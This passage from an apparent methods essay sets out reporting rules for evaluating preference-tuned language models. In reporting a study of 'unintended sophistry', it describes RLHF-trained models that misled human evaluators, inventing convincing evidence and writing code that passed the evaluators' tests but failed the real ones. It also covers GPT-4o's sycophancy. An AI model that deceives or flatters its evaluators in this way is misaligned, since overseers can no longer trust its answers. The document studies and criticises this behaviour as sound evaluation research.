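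The 1.5-point gap is therefore between DPO and further supervised fine-tuning. It is still useful evidence that a higher win rate can come with lower accuracy, but not that a new kind of preference tuning avoids this loss of accuracy. In the three smaller models, imitating the preferred responses was enough to beat the SFT model in about two-thirds of comparisons.

### Wrong answers that people approve

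The papers above measured preference and correctness on different prompts, so the two could disagree because the tasks differed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both on the same answers. This is the study of "unintended sophistry" that *The Policy Cliff* cites.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

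The researchers trained 7B models with PPO and tried three rewards. For question answering, they used either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or one trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

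Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. In the table, false approvals are the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

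| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. A paper that used these evaluators to measure progress would have reported three improvements.

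Evaluators remained careful, using the full three minutes on passages in both conditions and spending slightly more time on the tuned model's programs than on the earlier model's. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

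The time limit matters a great deal on QuALITY because reading 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so evaluators could only search the passage for support. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The result applies to raters who cannot fully check an answer, which is common when companies collect ratings quickly. It may not apply to careful experts.

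### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little chance to become more accurate. The program cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. Asked to compare the full and shortened passages, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but not check it.

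The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, full passages for both models and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they restored the missing information problem but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement.

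The original researchers defended both choices in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They said developers with limited computing power often truncate text, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to read it. But the original paper presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it cannot answer.

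Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so they do not show whether the retrained model's wrong answers would also fool people. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passages, and they approved many more wrong answers after RLHF. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but not the finding that approval can rise without any gain in correctness.

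The programming result is less affected. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit, which may have lowered its accuracy. A limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### GPT-4o and the missing test

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators' ratings from user feedback, and accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. OpenAI trained its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly on such feedback.

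Unlike in the InstructGPT case, the benchmarks did not reveal the problem, because none of them measured sycophancy. Adding a mathematics or knowledge test to a win rate would not have revealed it either, since a model can answer exam questions correctly and still praise a user's bad plan.

A sycophancy test can have fixed answers too. A tester could ask each factual question twice, adding the user's mistaken opinion the second time, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. Users might well approve of the changed answers, but their approval would not affect the score.

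## What a paper should report, and the evidence for each rule

Ten reporting rules would have exposed most of the misleading results in the cases discussed so far. Six need almost no computing: naming the sources of the labels and scores, reporting length, recording the judge's version, choosing the main metric in advance, scoring the released model, and counting the variants tried.

### Name the training signal, the label source and the metric side by side

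A table with these three entries shows at once whether a model appears twice. In the CPO translation paper, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET would each have appeared twice. Writing out the training signal as a formula can also show what a method actually does, as it did with MMPO.

The table should also give the source of the training prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, so such a gain may not carry over to other prompts.

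This rule adds a few lines to a paper, but authors can list only the connections they know about, because companies often keep the training data of commercial judges secret.

### Use an evaluator unrelated to the signal

Without the human ratings at WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT would have looked like the best system in nearly every language pair.

An unrelated evaluator can be a program that checks answers, a group of people, or a judge from a company whose models did not label the training data. Adding a second judge on Arena-Hard requires another 1,000 verdicts per model. Teams without an unrelated evaluator can split their preference data and train a second reward model, or estimate undistorted scores with a method like MintAdjust, but both approaches can leave shared errors in place.

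### Plot the whole run and include the SFT baseline

A plot of win rate against KL distance or training steps shows the rise and fall that evaluating a single DPO checkpoint would miss. Evaluating ten checkpoints takes ten times as much work as evaluating one, though a few hundred prompts are enough to reveal a large drop. KL distances are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling.

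Including the SFT model takes little extra work because training starts from it. Without it, the reversal in the re-scored SimPO models would have been much harder to see.

Fixed-answer tests are also cheap to run, and they showed that InstructGPT had become worse at reading comprehension and translation. But they miss faults that no test covers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, and their scores depend on how a program reads the answers. In April 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a reply to multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this change raised Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the company's combined index, but Llama 4 Maverick only from 49 to 50.

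### Report length, the exact judge and the outputs

Papers should report average response length, which is easy to report and would show when a method like DPO has doubled the length of a model's answers. They should also report a length-controlled win rate, which takes one more regression. Controlling for length can remove credit for useful detail, so readers need the raw win rate as well.

A paper should report its judge's full setup, because the model's name alone does not identify the judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the combination of a model checkpoint, chat template, instructions, decoding settings, serving software and the program that reads the verdict, so changing any of these makes a new judge. In the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-32B chose the answer labelled as better in 82.4% of 102 pairs under neutral instructions and 58.8%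 under strict ones, counting ties as misses.

They also showed judges two identical answers, a test that is easy to run and in which any preference is an error. Qwen2.5-32B correctly called a tie all 102 times under both sets of instructions. Passing this test therefore does not show that a judge can recognize the better of two different answers.

Publishing a model's outputs lets other researchers re-judge the same answers after a company retires the original judge model. The text of 805 responses takes only a few megabytes, but authors may have to withhold private or dangerous material. A dated record of changes to the metric also helps. The *Leaderboard Changelog* from Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, records a 2026 change to its score for command-line reliability that shifted many models' results.

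### Choose the main metric before training

Readers of the PRO paper cannot tell whether Song and colleagues chose reward over BLEU as their main measure before or after seeing the scores.

A paper should report every metric it tested, because readers can't otherwise allow for differences that arise by chance. If a method has no effect and a paper tests it on six independent metrics, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is $1-0.95^6$, or 26%.

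Usami and colleagues decided in advance that a judge would pass if the lower confidence bound on its accuracy was at least 0.75. One judge reached 0.745, and they reported a miss. Such a plan takes little time to write, but it cannot make a poor metric good, and outsiders cannot check whether the authors ran pilot tests before writing it.

### Confidence intervals for win rates

Suppose a judge prefers a model's responses on 55% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The 95% confidence interval is

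$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{805}} = 0.55 \pm 0.034,$$

or 51.6% to 58.4%. The interval is somewhat narrower on AlpacaEval 2, where each verdict is a probability and not simply a win or a loss.

Comparing two models takes a different calculation if both answered the same prompts. Suppose model A beats a fixed opponent on 54% of the prompts and model B on 50%. Treating the two results as independent gives a difference of 4 ± 4.9 points, which could be noise. But suppose A won where B lost on 15% of the prompts, and B won where A lost on 11%. The interval is then

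$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.11-0.04^2}{805}} = 0.04 \pm 0.035,$$

which excludes zero. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend pairing results in this way.

*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* shows why readers need these intervals. The paper proposes a way to run DPO with less memory and tests it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 prompts, the judge preferred the new method's responses 34.6% of the time and the SFT model's 28.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. The paper gives no interval, but the same formula gives one of −0.9 to 12.9 for the 6.0-point lead. A second judge gave a lead of 7.8 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 14.6. Both judges and the model they judged belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

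MeZO, an older memory-saving method, clearly failed against the SFT baseline in that paper, losing by 11.6 points even though its training loss was at times slightly lower than the new method's.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. They leave out differences between training runs and any consistent bias in the judge, and using more prompts would not reduce either one.

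### Check a sample with people

Human ratings of a few hundred responses can reveal an automatic judge's bias and help correct it. They would also have tested the CPO paper's claim that its model matches or exceeds GPT-4.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. They apply it to answers that are correct or incorrect, but it also works for win rates, the example that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge chooses the tuned model when people do, and $q_0$ the probability that it chooses the opponent when people do. If people prefer the tuned model with probability $\theta$, the judge's expected win rate is

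$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a model that people prefer 50% of the time gets a win rate of 60% from the judge, and one that people prefer 60% of the time gets 66%. The judge overstates both win rates and shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 6.

An invented example shows how much the correction reduces precision. People compare 200 pairs of responses and prefer the tuned model in 120. The judge's choice matches theirs in 102 of those 120 pairs and in 60 of the other 80, so $q_1 = 0.85$ and $q_0 = 0.75$. On 805 further prompts, the judge gives the tuned model a win rate of 61%.

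| Estimate (invented data) | Win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 805 prompts | 61% | 57.6–64.4% |
| Judge with Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% | 49.4–70.6% |
| People alone, 200 comparisons | 60% | 53.2–66.8% |
| Both combined with PPI++ | 60% | 54.3–65.7% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it ignores the judge's errors. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from people alone because the method uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result and adjusts it:

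$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the win rate according to people, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the win rate according to the judge on the same comparisons, and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ is the win rate according to the judge on the larger set. The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

An advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that researchers can reuse the judge's error rates for other models, provided the rates are the same for all of them, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. Preference tuning can break this assumption, because a judge that favours long answers will have different error rates once a model's answers grow longer. Measuring the error rates again on the tuned model's responses is safer. The correction also becomes unstable with a weak judge, since halving $q_0+q_1-1$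 roughly doubles the width of the interval.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. Most papers would need more labels, because the corrected score in that example is 0% and the interval cannot extend below it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) made better use of scarce labels by restricting the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. A version of the method that also grouped responses by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative.

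The main drawback is time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers, who averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from different models and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one. At that pace, 200 comparisons take 24 to 35 hours. People who cannot fully check an answer may also approve wrong ones, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study.

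### Score the model that is released

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the score belonged to a different model. Meta's documentation described that model as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality".

The Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. With style control, it fell from second place to fifth. The version that Meta released publicly ranked 32nd on 12 April, although The Decoder notes that the differences between models' scores are often marginal.

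A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had released its open version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on early problems in running the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

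Authors should test one version of the model on every benchmark and release that version. This requires no extra experiments, though it may mean reporting a lower score. Companies can change a hosted model after release, so the paper should also name a dated version.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has a similar rule for models listed before their public release. Developers must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

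### Disclose how many variants were tried

Chatbot Arena let developers test variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069 on Arena. Arena attributed the difference to ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who submits many variants and keeps the best score can benefit from this noise.

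If several equally good variants have independent errors with standard error $s$, the best score will exceed the true one by about $1.5s$ for 10 variants, $2.0s$ for 27 and $2.2s$ for 50. The identical copies had intervals of roughly ±21 points, so $s$ was about 11, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 21 points by luck. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which fits the formula if $s$ is about 5. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant has received.

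Singh and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ.

Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. New votes do remove the effect of luck. But a developer who chooses among 27 variants by users' votes may also pick the one whose style users like most, and this would not show up in new votes from similar users.

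Under the 2026 policy, a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Developers can still test several variants in private, and the policy does not require them to publish how many they tested. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time.

Preference-tuning papers face the same problem when they try many settings. The standard error of a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts is about 1.8 points, so choosing the best of 27 equally good settings could raise the reported win rate by up to 3.5 points. The increase is smaller if the settings succeed and fail on the same prompts. Authors can avoid it by choosing the settings on separate prompts and scoring only the best one on the test set. They should still report how many settings they tried, though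 readers have to take the number on trust.

### Shared errors, inconsistent people and small budgets

Judges from different companies can still share errors, such as a liking for headings and lists. Suppose the errors of any two judges have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Averaging three judges then reduces the error variance by a third, and averaging a hundred reduces it by only about half. A different kind of evidence, such as a program's test results or a few human comparisons, is therefore more useful than a fourth judge.

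Human judgements are inconsistent too. Feng and colleagues measured this with SAGE, a test that presents pairs of answers in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. The best AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and the rate for people reached 33.2%.

Human inconsistency is a good reason to collect several verdicts on each pair and report how often people agree, but it does not show that AI judges are more accurate. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent on SAGE, and its bias would affect every comparison, whereas random human inconsistency tends to average out. Among the judges tested, the more consistent ones did tend to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between SAGE and *RewardBench 2*.

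Small research groups cannot afford every check. After the six rules that cost almost nothing to follow, the SFT baseline and fixed-answer tests give the most information for their cost. An unrelated judge for the final models and about 200 human comparisons for the main claim come next. A group that cannot afford the human comparisons can limit its claim to a higher win rate with a named judge.

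### What existing checklists require

McKinney and colleagues report that many journals now require authors to follow reporting guidelines. One of these, TRIPOD-LLM, is a checklist for medical studies of language models that emphasizes transparency and separate results for each task. McKinney and colleagues also recommend setting endpoints in advance, testing a locked model version, repeating runs, reporting confidence intervals and publishing the instructions given to AI judges. They suggest that people review a sample of the outputs when language models help with an evaluation.

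NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has a more general checklist. It covers limitations, error bars, experimental settings, computing resources and the instructions given to human participants, and authors may answer "no" with an explanation. It does not cover whether the evaluator helped to label the training data or how many variants the authors tried. Adding those two questions would create very little work for authors.

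### A sample reporting table

All the entries below are invented. A team tunes an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Its raw win rate rises by 10 points, but controlling for length halves the gain. The human comparisons are inconclusive, and the model gets worse at mathematics and more sycophantic.

| Item (invented) | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training signal | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
| Prompts and labels | 60,000 public chat prompts; preferences from a model by company X |
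| Main metric, fixed before training | Length-controlled win rate against a fixed opponent, 805 prompts |
| Judge | Dated model version from company Y; both orders; instructions and settings published |
| Known links between judge and training signal | None |
| Variants trained | 12, compared on 300 separate prompts |
| Length-controlled win rate after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of training | 42%, 45%, 45%, 43% |
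| Model scored | Released checkpoint, from 50% of training |
| Metrics tried | All reported below |
| Outputs | All responses and verdicts published |

| Measure (invented) | SFT | DPO | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 40% | 45% | +5 (1 to 9) |
| Raw win rate | 40% | 50% | +10 (6 to 14) |
| Average tokens per response | 210 | 330 | +120 (110 to 130) |
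| Preferred by people, 200 direct comparisons | 44% | 56% | +12 (−2 to 26) |
| Mathematics accuracy, 1,000 questions | 62.0% | 59.5% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user disagrees, 500 questions | 14% | 19% | +5 (2 to 8) |
| KL distance from the SFT model | 0 | 14 | – |
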